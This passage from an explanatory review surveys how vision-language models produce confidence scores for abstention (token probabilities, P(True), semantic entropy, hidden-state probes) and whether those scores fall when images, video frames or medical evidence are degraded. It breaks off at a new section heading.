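The researchers also tried to improve the scores without further training, by showing each model examples of its own earlier answers over four rounds. A related paper on the same two models, *Confidence and Correctness Are Indistinguishable to a Prompted Model on Multimodal Geometry*, describes the two versions of this method. One reused the answers the model had been most confident in, and the other reused the correct answers. *Cheap When Confident* found no statistically detectable difference between them in accuracy or calibration.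 A test on 40 problems could easily have missed a modest effect, but neither version gave Pixtral a score that a threshold could use.

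## Where the confidence number comes from

A threshold can work only as well as the confidence score it is applied to. Engineers get that score from five main sources: the probabilities of the answer's tokens, the model's judgment of whether an answer is correct, a confidence that the model states in words or numbers, agreement among repeated answers, and a separate program that examines the model's internal activations or compares the input with stored examples.

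| Source | Input | Computation | Access needed | Extra cost | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token probability | The question and the answer | Maximum, margin, entropy or average of the probabilities | Token probabilities | Almost none | Doubt about wording looks like doubt about content |
| Model's verdict | The question, often with a proposed answer | Probability of "true" or "I know" | Token probabilities; training access for "I know" | About one more run of the model | The model finds its own mistakes plausible |
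| Self-report | A request to state confidence | Reading the number or phrase | Text only | A short extra reply | Values are too high and bunched together |
| Agreement | The same question, asked repeatedly | How concentrated the answers are | Text only | Several more answers | An error repeated every time looks certain |
| Probe or distance | Activations, or a numerical summary of the input | A small classifier, or distance to known examples | Activations or a separate model, plus examples | Little per question, but someone must collect the examples | New questions differ from the examples |

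### Maximum, margin and entropy

Suppose a model sees a blurred departure board and gives four possible sailing times the probabilities 0.60, 0.30, 0.05 and 0.05. The maximum probability is 0.60. The margin, which is the gap between the top two options, is 0.30. The entropy in bits is

−(0.60 log₂ 0.60 + 0.30 log₂ 0.30 + 2 × 0.05 log₂ 0.05) ≈ 1.40

Certainty would give 0 bits and four equally likely times would give 2, so lower entropy means higher confidence.

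The three measures can disagree. If another board produces 0.60, 0.14, 0.13 and 0.13, the maximum is the same, but the margin rises to 0.46, suggesting more confidence, while the entropy rises to 1.60, suggesting less. With correct probabilities, Chow's rule would need only the maximum, because that is the chance that the chosen time is right. The margin and entropy are worth trying because the probabilities are usually incorrect.

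A language model's calibration depends on the format of the question. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, tested Anthropic models with up to 52 billion parameters. The largest were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions when the prompt listed the options with letters, so that each answer was a single token. Replacing the last option with "none of the above" made both accuracy and calibration much worse, and the models seemed biased against choosing it. Adding "I don't know" to the options may therefore not be a good way to get a model to abstain. A version trained to be a helpful assistant was badly overconfident, but temperature scaling with T = 2.5 largely corrected this on three tests.

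Free text is harder, because the probability of a sentence also depends on its wording and length. A ten-token sentence whose tokens each have a probability of 0.9 has a probability of 0.35. At twenty tokens it is 0.12, even if the extra ten only make the sentence more polite. The usual correction, length normalisation, takes the average of the log-probabilities over the N tokens:

exp((1/N) Σ log p_i)

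Both sentences then score 0.9. But length normalisation can hide uncertainty about the one token that matters. In a ten-token sentence about the next ferry, nine tokens might each have a probability of 0.98, while the digit that distinguishes 14:10 from 14:40 has a probability of 0.5. The sentence still scores 0.92, even though the time is a guess. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024) acknowledge in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* that length normalisation has had some practical success but has little theoretical justification.

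### P(True) and P(IK)

Kadavath and colleagues also asked the model to judge its own answer. They sampled an answer, put it into a new prompt as a "proposed answer", and asked whether it was (A) true or (B) false. P(True) is the probability the model assigns to (A). This avoids the problem of wording, because "14:10" and "ten past two" should get the same verdict.

Without worked examples in the prompt, P(True) stayed close to 50% for most answers and was poorly calibrated. Adding twenty examples helped, mainly by improving calibration. Showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them also helped, though less for long answers such as programs. With these aids, the answers that the largest model rated above 50% were right far more often than its answers overall. Models were still worse at judging their own answers than at judging options written by people,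 which is to be expected because a model's wrong answers are ones it was likely to generate.

P(IK), short for the probability that "I know", is estimated before the model gives an answer. Kadavath and colleagues added an extra output to the model and trained it on trivia questions, each of which the model had answered 30 times. If 20 of those answers were right, the training data contained 20 copies of the question labelled "I know" and 10 labelled "I don't know", so the target probability was two-thirds.

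On new trivia questions, P(IK) had an AUROC of 0.864. When trained on trivia alone, it also ranked arithmetic questions well, with an AUROC of 0.928. On a task that required guessing the last word of a passage, its AUROC was only 0.606, compared with 0.853 when the training data included that task. Its values there were also uniformly low, so a model using a threshold that worked for trivia would have withheld nearly every answer.

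P(IK) measures the chance that a model will answer correctly, which it can sometimes do without knowing the answer. Kadavath and colleagues give an example they credit to Owain Evans, in which a model asked for a composite number between 1 and 100 would be right about 75% of the time if it picked numbers at random.

### Stated confidence

The easiest way to get a confidence score is to ask the model for one. This works with any model that returns text, even if its provider does not reveal token probabilities, but the scores tend to be too high. Byun (2026), in *Overconfidence and Calibration in Medical VQA*, tested three families of vision-language models on questions about medical images and found that overconfidence persisted in larger models and under different prompts, including requests for step-by-step reasoning and several ways of asking for confidence. According to the study's project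 page, *Hallucination-Aware Calibration*, accuracy in the Qwen3-VL family rose from 56% to 65% between the smallest and largest models, while average confidence rose from 86% to 95%.

Rescaling can lower such numbers, but it doesn't help if they rank answers badly. Sabbaghziarani, Ghazvinian and colleagues (2026), in *Answer or Defer?*, asked eight open models whether 3,888 brain MRI slices showed a tumour or another gross abnormality. The slices came from patients treated for glioma, a type of brain tumour, and from healthy volunteers. For the four models with a suitable breakdown of results, average confidence varied more with which answer the model gave than with whether that answer was right.

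Suppose a model always reports 90% confidence when it answers "tumour" and 70% when it answers "normal". If every slice in a collection shows a tumour, the 90% answers are all right and the 70% answers are all wrong, so confidence ranks every right answer above every wrong one. In healthy volunteers, the ranking is reversed. A hospital that tested the score on its cancer patients would be misled about how well it works in screening. In the actual data, for two of the models, accepting every "tumour" answer covered more slices at a 20% error limit than any confidence threshold did.

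It is also unclear how much confidence phrases such as "I think" and "probably" stand for. If a model used "perhaps" consistently, even if differently from people, software could translate it into a confidence number. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for this consistency on 11 datasets. They estimated the confidence behind each sentence by sampling more answers and finding the share that did not contradict it. They then averaged these estimates over all the sentences in which a model used a given phrase.

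Translating phrases into confidence values worked passably within a dataset and worse across datasets. For GPT-5, a phrase's value differed from the confidence of new sentences by an average of 0.11 when they came from the same dataset and 0.26 when they came from other datasets. The phrases were also hard to tell apart by value. Within a dataset, the standard deviation of their values was typically 8% to 29% of the mean, depending on the model.

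The order of the phrases looked more stable, but mostly when sentences with no hedge were included. For Qwen3-32B, the average rank correlation between datasets was 0.88 with those sentences and 0.27 without them. Most models showed a notable drop, although the much smaller Qwen3-1.7B kept its ranking. A program that reads hedges can therefore get some information from whether a model hedges, but usually not much from which phrase it uses.

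Liu and Cohan treat agreement among samples as the model's actual confidence, so a model that repeats the same mistake in every sample counts as confident. Their results show that two sources of confidence disagree, but not which one better predicts correct answers.

### Agreement among samples

A model that is guessing will often give different answers when the software asks again. The simplest measure of output consistency is the share of samples that give the most common answer, but the software has to decide which answers count as the same. Semantic entropy, the method that Farquhar and colleagues developed, groups answers by meaning:

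1. Sample several answers to the question. Their main experiments used ten.
2. Put two answers in the same group if each implies the other, given the question. A language model makes this judgement.
3. Compute the entropy of the groups.

Here are ten hypothetical answers to a question about when the ferry sails.

| Answer | Times given | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| "14:10" | 3 | 14:10 |
| "Ten past two" | 2 | 14:10 |
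| "It sails at 14:10" | 1 | 14:10 |
| "14:40" | 2 | 14:40 |
| "Twenty to three" | 1 | 14:40 |
| "15:10" | 1 | 15:10 |

The groups contain six, three and one answers, so the semantic entropy is

−(0.6 log₂ 0.6 + 0.3 log₂ 0.3 + 0.1 log₂ 0.1) ≈ 0.44 + 0.52 + 0.33 ≈ 1.30 bits

Treating every wording as a different answer would give 2.45 bits. The extra 1.15 bits are uncertainty about how to phrase the time, which doesn't matter to someone waiting for a ferry. The full method also weights the answers by their token probabilities, but a version that only counts the answers performed about as well and needs only their text.

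Farquhar and colleagues averaged results over 30 combinations of question sets and models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families. Semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.698 for P(True) and 0.691 for entropy without grouping. A classifier trained on the models' hidden states scored 0.687, and did worse when trained on questions from a different dataset.

Grouping answers requires judgement and can go wrong. In one example, some answers dated the launch of a television service to 1998 and others to 1 October 1998. The software put these in separate groups and treated the model as uncertain, although the difference probably didn't matter for the question.

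A more serious limit is that agreement cannot reveal an error the model makes every time. If glare makes a 1 look like a 4, the model may answer "14:40" ten times out of ten. The semantic entropy is then 0, as it would be for ten correct answers, and a hundred samples would not change that. Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to detect "confabulations", meaning wrong answers that vary with irrelevant details such as the random seed. They exclude mistakes that a model has learned from faulty data or makes through systematic errors in reasoning.

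Rephrasing a question catches some errors that repeating it misses. *Selective Prediction For Open-Ended Question Answering in Black-Box Vision-Language Models* uses a second model to rephrase a question about an image and checks whether the answer stays the same. This can expose an answer that depends on the question's wording. It won't help with errors caused by glare in the image, because rephrasing the question doesn't change the image.

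### Probes on hidden states

All the sources so far use a model's output. A probe uses the hidden states, the lists of numbers that each layer computes for each token. To build one, researchers run the model on questions with known answers, record the hidden states, and train a small classifier to predict from those states whether the model's answer was right. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) instead trains probes to predict semantic entropy, so the model doesn't have to generate ten answers to every new question.

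Yao, Kulshrestha and colleagues (2025), in *Reading Between the Lines*, built probes to detect text-reading errors, such as taking a 50 mph sign for 60 mph. Agreement is an awkward measure here because they scored it by the share of matching characters, and "14:10" and "14:40" match in four characters out of five even though they are different ferry times. Their method, Latent Representation Probing, has several versions. The one that did best on average trains a separate probe on each layer's hidden states, keeps the five that do best on a validation set, and takes a majority vote. A related version uses attention weights, which show how strongly the answer's tokens draw on each part of the image.

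The comparison used four collections of questions about text in documents, charts, street scenes and video. The table shows the average share of correct decisions, where a decision is correct if the system gave a right answer or withheld a wrong one.

| Method | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Gemma3-12B |
|---|---|---|
| Token probability | 0.669 | 0.660 |
| Self-rating from 1 to 5 | 0.604 | 0.455 |
| Agreement among five answers | 0.646 | 0.714 |
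| Model trained to judge answers | 0.722 | 0.667 |
| Vote of hidden-state probes | 0.750 | 0.727 |

The advantage over the best alternative was modest, about three percentage points for Qwen and one for Gemma, and other methods did better on some collections. Probes usually worked better on the hidden states of middle layers than on those of the last layers. Yao and colleagues suggest that training a model to follow instructions mainly alters the later layers and damages their confidence signal.

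Probes can do poorly on questions unlike those they were trained on. When trained only on a small set of charts, maps and web pages, Qwen's probes averaged 0.537 on the other three collections, compared with 0.680 for agreement among answers. Probes trained on the largest and most varied collection did better, scoring 0.668 against 0.631 for agreement, but that collection had 10,000 questions, more than many users of a model could afford to label.

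Yao and colleagues also tested probes on images with the text masked or blurred and on questions about text that wasn't there, among other changes. The average score was 0.825, which they take as evidence that the probes learned a general signal of uncertainty. This evidence is weaker than it looks, because most answers are presumably wrong when the text is masked, and a probe that always abstained would then get a high score too.

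### Distance from known examples

Another approach measures how close a new input is to familiar ones. The model converts each input into an embedding, a list of numbers that places similar inputs near each other. Each class of answer has a prototype, a representative point among its examples. Confidence can depend on the distance to the nearest prototype, or on the margin between the distances to the nearest and the next nearest. An input at distances of 2 and 5 from its two closest prototypes is fairly clear. An input at 2 and 2.1 is ambiguous, and one at 20 and 23 resembles none of the examples, even though its margin is as wide as in the clear case.

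*Prototype-Based Selective Prediction for Multimodal Instruction Models* (Soares, Vital Brazil and colleagues) uses both measures without retraining the underlying model. It reports better results than with the maximum probability on CLINC150, a set of requests to a digital assistant, and on medical image questions. The method can also show a user the nearest prototype as an explanation for abstaining. *Leveraging Data to Say No* (Sarkar, Li and colleagues, 2026) takes embeddings from a separate vision-language model such as CLIP, so its approach works with any answering model and extends to open-ended tasks such as captioning.

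Distance is a good guide to whether an input is unusual, but it is less reliable for judging whether the detail that determines the answer is legible, because two photographs of the same departure board may be almost identical except for one smudged digit.

### Confident answers that barely use the image

A vision-language model receives the image as a series of tokens placed before the question and predicts an answer from both, but nothing forces the answer to depend on the image. If someone asks what colour the lifebuoy on a ferry is, the question alone makes "orange" very likely, because the model was trained on many descriptions of orange lifebuoys. The model may therefore give "orange" a high probability even when the lifebuoy in the picture is white or too dark to see.

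Most of the sources above would miss this. The token probability is high, repeated answers agree, and the model will probably say "orange" is correct if asked. An ordinary probe learns only which hidden states go with right answers, and "orange" is usually right.

Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues (2026), in *Grounded or Guessing?*, cite earlier findings that some parts of these networks attend up to five times more strongly to text than to image tokens, and that blanking the image sometimes hardly changes the probabilities of the answers. Their remedy, called BICR, trains a probe on each question twice, once with the real image and once with a black rectangle. For questions that the model answered correctly, the training adds a penalty of

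max(0, γ − (c_real − c_black))

where c_real and c_black are the probe's confidence with each image and γ is the smallest gap allowed. If γ is 0.2 and the two confidences are 0.80 and 0.75, the penalty is 0.15. It disappears once the black image lowers confidence by at least 0.2. After training, the probe needs only the real image.

In a test on five models and about 30,500 questions, BICR had an average AUROC of 0.786 and a calibration error of 7.1%, better on both than seven other estimators. The contrast with a black image therefore helps predict whether an answer is correct. These results don't establish that the probe detects when a model answers without using a real image, and a later experiment suggests that it doesn't.

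### How much medical work a model could do alone

That experiment is part of the most useful comparison of these sources. In *Calibrated Triage, Not Autonomy*, Khanmohammadi, Thind and Ghassemi (2026) tested seven estimators on medical image questions to find out how many questions a model could safely answer without review. They have since reanalysed the study and retitled it *Adapt or Calibrate?* (2026). The new version tests nine estimators but does not cover semantic entropy or distance from examples.

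The five models are open and general-purpose, with no special medical training. They answered questions from SLAKE (radiology), GMAI-MMBench (more than forty kinds of clinical task) and PATH-VQA (pathology), and GPT-5-mini graded the answers. To simulate a hospital that has no labelled medical data for training, the researchers trained four probes on 20,000 questions about everyday photographs. They used half of the medical questions to set thresholds and the other half for testing.

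| Estimator | AUROC, SLAKE | AUROC, GMAI | AUROC, PATH-VQA | Calibration error, SLAKE | Certified share, SLAKE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average token log-probability | 0.659 | 0.626 | 0.651 | – | 11.5% |
| Average token entropy | 0.658 | 0.625 | 0.653 | – | 11.5% |
| P(True) | 0.646 | 0.617 | 0.561 | 24.0% | 9.9% |
| Self-rating from 0 to 100 | 0.632 | 0.557 | 0.573 | 30.1% | 0% |
| Average over ten paraphrases | 0.634 | 0.608 | 0.641 | 15.0% | 3.6% |
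| SAPLMA (probe) | 0.628 | 0.580 | 0.575 | 12.9% | 0% |
| InternalInspector (probe) | 0.681 | 0.603 | 0.614 | 3.1% | 7.6% |
| CCPS (probe) | 0.543 | 0.523 | 0.556 | 17.7% | 0% |
| BICR (probe) | 0.695 | 0.627 | 0.589 | 20.3% | 6.0% |

The last column shows the share of answers that the system could release with 95% confidence that the error rate is at most 20%. The same threshold applies to all five models.

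No estimator is clearly best. BICR has the highest AUROC on two datasets, but across the 15 pairs of model and dataset, none of the others differs from it significantly. Good calibration did not guarantee a usable threshold either. InternalInspector had by far the lowest calibration error on SLAKE, yet it certified fewer answers than token probabilities, which the model already produces. A certificate depends on the answers with the very highest scores being almost free of errors. Similarly, in the first version of the study, the weakest estimators assigned high confidence to 41–45% of their errors, compared with 1–4% for the best probe.

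Token probabilities also add the least time. On Qwen3-VL-8B, an answer took 248 milliseconds, and token probabilities added less than one millisecond. BICR added 176 milliseconds, P(True) added 199, and the ten paraphrases added more than two and a half seconds.

To see what the scores were based on, Khanmohammadi and colleagues trained a simple classifier that used only the text of the question. It ranked answers better than BICR on all three datasets, with an AUROC of 0.786 on SLAKE and 0.782 on PATH-VQA. Unlike BICR, it was trained on medical questions. Even so, much of the apparent skill at spotting errors can come from detecting which kinds of question a model tends to get right.

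The models did use the images overall, since they lost 61% of their correct answers when shown a black image. On GMAI-MMBench, the researchers also replaced images with unrelated photographs and picked out the answers that never changed. These answers were 1.7 percentage points less accurate than the rest, so confidence in them should have been lower by about that much. P(True) gave them 1.4 points less confidence. All four probes gave them slightly more, although the difference was not significant for BICR, possibly because the hidden states carry information about the picture even when the answer doesn't depend on it. The accuracy gap was small, and only one dataset allowed the test.

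The first version estimated that a model could take over roughly a third of radiology questions and almost no pathology questions at a 20% error limit. The revision shows that this share depends heavily on the choice of threshold. With BICR, the best threshold in hindsight would release 34.6% of SLAKE answers, but the threshold that the researchers could certify in advance releases 6.0%. Both figures are for one threshold shared by all five models, strong and weak. When the researchers certified a separate threshold for each model, the three most accurate models could each answer between 48% and 55% of SLAKE questions with their best estimators. No threshold qualified on PATH-VQA, where every model was right less than half the time.

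*Uncertainty Is Not a Safety Net for Clinical VQA* (Fazla, Testoni and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern with eight estimators and 12 models: the estimates were worst where the models were least accurate. This is a problem because abstention is most needed when a model is weak.

Labelled medical questions help, but the best way to use them varies. With 1,000 from SLAKE, using half to retrain BICR and half to set the threshold raised the certified share for the five models together from 6.8% to 37.6%. With only 500, Qwen3-VL-8B did better when all of them were used to set the threshold, with a certified share of 48.7% compared with 5.1%. Without any labels, a hospital could only pick a round number as the threshold. With a threshold of 0.8 on the two best probes, more than 20% of the accepted answers were wrong in 12 of the 28 cases where any were accepted.

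A 20% error rate is far too high for most medical uses. With a 10% error limit, no single threshold for all five models qualified in the main experiments, though some individual models could answer up to about a quarter of SLAKE questions. With a 5% limit, no threshold qualified.

The answers that a model could give alone also came disproportionately from lower-risk questions. Khanmohammadi and colleagues sorted question types by how much harm an error might do, using tiers that a language model drafted and no clinician checked. On SLAKE, the most serious tier made up 14.9% of all answers but only 5.3% of those that BICR would release under the best threshold in hindsight. A doctor who delegated those answers would still have to handle most of the questions in the most serious tier.

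## Whether confidence falls when the evidence gets worse

A hospital or port that sets its confidence threshold on clear images will eventually receive dark, blurred or incomplete ones. The threshold stays useful if confidence falls with accuracy. If confidence doesn't fall, the system keeps answering and gets more of its answers wrong. Researchers test this by asking a model the same questions with good and poor evidence, then comparing its confidence scores.

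### Fewer frames from the same video

Ortiz (2026), in *Explicit Abstention Knobs for Predictable Reliability in Video Question Answering*, ran this test on Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash with 300 multiple-choice questions from NExT-QA, a collection about short everyday videos. The questions were split equally among three types: descriptive questions, questions about the order of events, and questions about why or how something happened. The model received up to 18 still frames from each video, 12 spread evenly over its length and 6 more from the middle third. In the degraded condition, it received only 6 evenly spaced frames.

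For each question, the model picked one of five options and gave a probability between 0 and 1 that its answer was correct. Software then withheld answers whose probability was below a threshold. This worked well when the model had the full set of frames. With every answer released, the error rate was 23.6%. A threshold of 0.71 cut it to 9.4% at 63.7% coverage, and a threshold of 0.92 cut it to 1.9% at 17.3% coverage, although the 1.9% is one error in 52 answers.

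With 6 frames, the overall error rate rose to 27.4%. At the same threshold of 0.71, coverage fell to 53.7% and the error rate was 9.3%. Mean self-reported confidence fell only from 0.832 to 0.804, and the median stayed at 0.9. Ortiz concludes that a threshold gives real control over errors while the evidence stays the same, but that this control is "not epistemic", because the model's confidence hardly changed when it lost two-thirds of its frames.

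### Warrant

Ortiz judges confidence by a different standard from calibration. The *warrant* of an answer, written ζ(e), is its best achievable predictability given the evidence e. In other words, it is the confidence that a perfect reasoner would have after seeing only that evidence. Ortiz proposes that a model's confidence p should never exceed the warrant by more than a small tolerance δ:

p ≤ ζ(e) + δ

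Suppose a lorry hides the departure board in a photograph of a harbour, and the ferry sails at 14:10 in 60% of all harbour photographs that look like this one. The warrant for "14:10" is 0.6. A model that gives this answer with 90% confidence breaks the rule, even if the ferry does sail at 14:10. In a photograph taken after the lorry has left, with "14:10" legible on the board, the warrant is close to 1.

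Warrant sets only an upper limit on confidence. A weak model might misread half of all perfectly sharp boards while reporting 90% confidence. That would satisfy the rule, because the evidence justifies near-certainty, but the model would still be badly overconfident. A model whose confidence matched its success rate for every possible state of the evidence would satisfy the rule automatically, since no model can be right more often than the warrant allows. Ordinary calibration doesn't guarantee this, because it averages over questions with good and bad evidence.

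### Did confidence fall too little?

Ortiz did not estimate how much confidence the evidence warranted for any answer, so the experiment can show whether confidence followed correctness but not that it was higher than warranted. The following table shows the reported percentages converted to counts for the threshold of 0.71.

| | 18 frames | 6 frames |
|---|---|---|
| Answers above the threshold | 191 | 161 |
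| Of these, wrong | 18 (9%) | 15 (9%) |
| Answers below the threshold | 105 | 131 |
| Of these, wrong | 52 (50%) | 65 (50%) |

When the frames were removed, the error rates among released and withheld answers stayed the same, and only the sizes of the two groups changed. The model made ten more mistakes, and the system released 30 fewer answers. If confidence had not fallen, coverage would have stayed near 64% and the error rate among released answers would probably have risen. Overall accuracy fell by 3.8 percentage points and mean confidence by 2.8, a reasonable match.

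Ortiz expected a much larger drop and compares the results with a 67% fall in confidence, proportional to the reduction in frames. That would have lowered mean confidence from 0.83 to about 0.28 for answers that were right 73% of the time, and the system would have withheld nearly all of them. Ortiz acknowledges as a limitation that the number of frames is a poor measure of information, because many frames of the same scene show the same thing. In a control experiment, heavily compressing the images raised the overall error rate by only 0.6 percentage points, which also suggests that the amount of data is a poor measure of information.

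In one of the study's examples, the model had to say how a brown dog in a video keeps a white dog down. It answered correctly with a confidence of 1.00 when given 18 frames, but wrongly with a confidence of 0.70 when given 6. Ortiz presents the wrong answer as overconfidence, but 0.70 is just below the threshold of 0.71, so the system would have withheld it.

The breakdown by type of question supports Ortiz better.

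| Question type | Released with 18 frames | Released with 6 frames |
|---|---|---|
| Why or how | 57, of which 3 wrong | 40, of which 1 wrong |
| Order of events | 53, of which 9 wrong | 40, of which 3 wrong |
| Descriptive | 81, of which 6 wrong | 81, of which 11 wrong |

On descriptive questions, coverage did not fall and the number of errors nearly doubled. On the other two types, coverage fell more than it needed to. These changes offset each other, so the overall error rate stayed at 9% partly because of the mix of questions. Someone who asked only descriptive questions would have seen it rise from 7% to 14%. The five extra errors could be due to chance, or the model may treat descriptive questions as easy however few frames it has. One frame is usually enough to answer them, but only if it shows the relevant moment.

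### Only half of the video

Ortiz also tried a more drastic cut, taking all 6 frames from either the first or the second half of the video. If a question is about how the video ends, frames from the first half lack the evidence needed to answer it, however redundant the video is.

This experiment measured confidence from token probabilities as well as self-reports. In a separate run, the model replied with a single letter, and Ortiz rescaled the probabilities of the letters A to E to add up to 1 and took the largest as the model's confidence. Accuracy differs between the two runs because the prompts differ.

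| Frames | Accuracy, letter prompt | Mean top-option probability | Accuracy, self-report prompt | Mean self-reported confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 18 | 82.4% | 0.871 | 76.4% | 0.818 |
| 6, whole video | 81.3% | 0.876 | 72.6% | 0.786 |
| 6, first half | 77.3% | 0.861 | 74.3% | 0.792 |
| 6, second half | 78.7% | 0.872 | 74.7% | 0.800 |

(The means of 0.832 and 0.804 given earlier cover only the questions on which both prompts produced a valid reply.)

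With frames from the first half only, accuracy under the letter prompt fell by 5.1 percentage points, while the top-option probability fell by 1.0 point. With the second half only, accuracy fell by 3.7 points and the probability did not fall. The gap between confidence and accuracy grew from about 5 points to about 9. This is the study's best evidence that a confidence score failed to respond to missing evidence, though a 5-point drop is only about 15 answers out of 300.

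Self-reported confidence did better. It fell by 2.6 points with the first half and 1.8 with the second, while accuracy under that prompt fell by 2.1 and 1.7. Ortiz argues that the overconfidence must lie in the model's internal representations because both scores show it, but the two scores behaved differently. The top-option probability rose slightly when the model was given 6 frames from the whole video instead of 18, but accuracy under the letter prompt fell by only 1.1 points, so only a small drop in probability would be expected.

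### How to measure warrant

Measuring warrant requires knowing what a perfect reasoner would conclude, and natural videos don't come with that information. Showing the same 6 frames to a panel of people or a stronger model would give only a lower bound on warrant, because someone else might do better. To show that a model's confidence exceeds its warrant, a researcher needs the exact value or an upper bound.

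Artificial images can provide the exact value. An experiment could work like this:

1. Generate thousands of pictures of departure boards, with the ferry sailing at 14:10 in 70% of them and at 14:40 in the rest. Tell the model these frequencies.
2. Leave some boards clear, so that the warrant for the time shown is 1.
3. On others, cover the digit that distinguishes the two times. The warrant for "14:10" is now 0.7.
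4. Make some boards faulty, so that they show the wrong one of the two times in 20% of cases, and tell the model so. If a faulty board shows 14:10, the warrant for that time is 0.7 × 0.8 / (0.7 × 0.8 + 0.3 × 0.2), or about 0.90.
5. As a control, cover an equally large patch of sky, which should change nothing.
6. Compare the model's confidence with both the warrant and its accuracy in each group.

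*TRAPSBench* (Pramono, Cai and Kulkarni, 2026) comes close to this design. It contains 1,404 pairs of videos made with a physics simulator. The outcome can be determined from one video in each pair, but a single change in the other, such as a wall that hides a collision, makes this impossible. The pairs show that certainty is unwarranted for the changed video, but not how much confidence would be justified. Researchers could find this out by running the simulator from many starting positions that fit the visible frames and counting the outcomes.

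A less demanding test checks whether a model combines its evidence consistently. *The Illusion of Grounding* (2026) measures how strongly a model favours one answer over another when it has only an image, only a text, or both. If the two sources are independent given the answer, Bayes' rule requires their log-odds to add. For example, a model with no initial preference might favour 14:10 by 4:1 from a photograph and 14:40 by 3:1 from a timetable. With both, it should favour 14:10 by 4:3, a probability of 57%. The test doesn't require knowing how much confidence the evidence warrants, but it can't detect a model that is overconfident in its reading of the photograph.

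### Covering the object that matters

In *Evidence-Order Calibration for Selective Visual Reasoning under Progressive Loss of Question-Critical Evidence*, Muhamath (2026) covered the object that each question was about, whereas reducing the number of frames removes evidence regardless of its relevance to the question. The study tested a small open model, Qwen2.5-VL-3B, on 176 questions about photographs, mostly on the identity, colour, material or shape of an object. A grey rectangle covered 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% and then 100% of the box around the object.

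Covering the relevant part of the photograph lowered accuracy from 64.2% to 35.8%. Covering an equally large area elsewhere lowered it by only 0.6 percentage points, so the larger drop came from losing the relevant evidence. Average token-probability confidence also fell when the relevant part was covered, from about 0.73 to 0.57.

Confidence in individual answers was much more erratic. It rose in 44% of the steps in which more of the object disappeared, and at least once in 92% of the questions. The second figure would have been 94% if a coin toss had decided the direction of every step. Some of these rises are harmless, because they may be tiny and because a red car is still visibly red with a quarter of it covered. But a user could not have relied on a change in confidence to tell whether a particular photograph had become less informative.

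Yet the same score ranked right answers above wrong ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.77. AUROC mostly compares different questions, whereas the evidence test compares versions of the same question. A score can therefore be lower for questions about materials than for easier questions about colours, and still not fall when the object is covered.

Muhamath then trained two probes on the model's hidden states and output scores. One learned only to predict whether the answer was right. The other was also penalized when its score failed to fall as more of the object was hidden, a finer-grained version of the black-image comparison that Khanmohammadi and colleagues used for BICR. The penalty reduced the share of steps at which the score rose from 33% to 30%, and it also helped when the test used blurring instead of grey rectangles. But although the probes' scores followed the evidence better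 than the model's own token probabilities did, they were worse at choosing which answers to release. At about 50% coverage, the error rate was 36% with either probe and 27% with token probabilities.

These results come from one small model, and software did most of the image checking. Some failures may also be more persistent than the averages suggest. *The Visual Insensitivity Gap* (2026) shows six examples in which three models all gave a wrong answer with confidence above 0.99, and removing the relevant part of the image had almost no effect on the prediction.

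### Calibration across different amounts of evidence

Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, explain with a short calculation why a calibrated score can ignore the evidence. Take one question presented with several different sets of evidence. For each set, let g be the model's confidence minus its actual chance of success. The average squared error then splits into two parts:

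average of g² = (average of g)² + variance of g

The first part is zero if confidence is right on average for that question, and the second is zero only if confidence rises and falls by as much as the chance of success. Suppose a model succeeds 0%, 10% and 80% of the time with three sets of evidence, and its confidence stays at 30%. It is perfectly calibrated, because 30% of its answers are right. But the gaps between its confidence and its success rate are 0.3, 0.2 and −0.5, and their variance is 0.127.

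The researchers found this kind of failure in text models. In one test, each question required three facts, each in a separate paragraph, and irrelevant paragraphs replaced any that were left out so that the amount of text stayed the same. The confidence score was the probability that the model would answer instead of asking for more information. On questions where each fact led to the next, the model's confidence averaged 0.71 when it had the first two paragraphs, but it answered correctly only 6% of the time. Its confidence rose with every relevant paragraph, including those that were useless without the last one.

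A medical case shows the same pattern. A newborn boy has a swollen abdomen and is vomiting bile, and the correct diagnosis, Hirschsprung disease, depends on a biopsy. With only the patient's history, Qwen3.5-9B was right in 2 out of 10 attempts and had a confidence of 0.96. Adding an X-ray raised its success to 4 out of 10 and its confidence to 0.99. With the biopsy too, it was right every time and its confidence was 1.00. A confidence threshold of 0.95 would have accepted all of these answers.

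Li and colleagues then trained the models to match their confidence to their success rate with each set of evidence, which they estimated from ten sampled answers. For the newborn, confidence became 0.50 with the history, 0.51 with the X-ray and 0.97 with the biopsy. In the three-paragraph test, the figure of 0.71 fell to 0.16. Training only on questions with complete evidence worked less well by every measure, presumably because the models learned which questions are hard but had no examples of missing evidence.

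This training teaches the model to match its confidence to its own success rate, not to warrant in Ortiz's sense. The same two paragraphs are enough for a model that remembers the missing third fact, but not for one that doesn't. The success rate is more useful for deciding whether to answer, but an auditor who wants to know whether an answer rests on the documents supplied would still have to check that separately.

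### No image at all

The simplest test is to remove the image, but the result is easy to misread. *Evaluating Cross-Signal Coherence in Mammography Vision-Language Models* (2026) removed breast scans or replaced them with blank or unrelated images, and offered "none of the above" as the correct answer in those cases. MedGemma, a medical model from Google, kept choosing a diagnostic category, with an average confidence of about 95 out of 100. On real scans, its confidence in the correct category averaged 60. The two figures are not directly comparable, because the first measures confidence in the category the model chose and the second measures confidence in the correct one.

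A Qwen model answered "none of the above" with high confidence when the scan was missing, but it also gave that answer to real scans, and its confidence in the correct category averaged 2.9. Testing it only on blank images would have made it look much better at recognizing missing evidence, even though it rejected almost everything.

Confidence can also depend on whether there is an image, regardless of what the image shows. *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* (2026) replaced images with detailed written descriptions, and the models became less accurate and severely overconfident. Accuracy and calibration both partly recovered when a program drew a new image from each description. The new image could not contain more information about the original than the description did, so the recovery must have come from the format of the input.

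### Telling a model to abstain on unclear images

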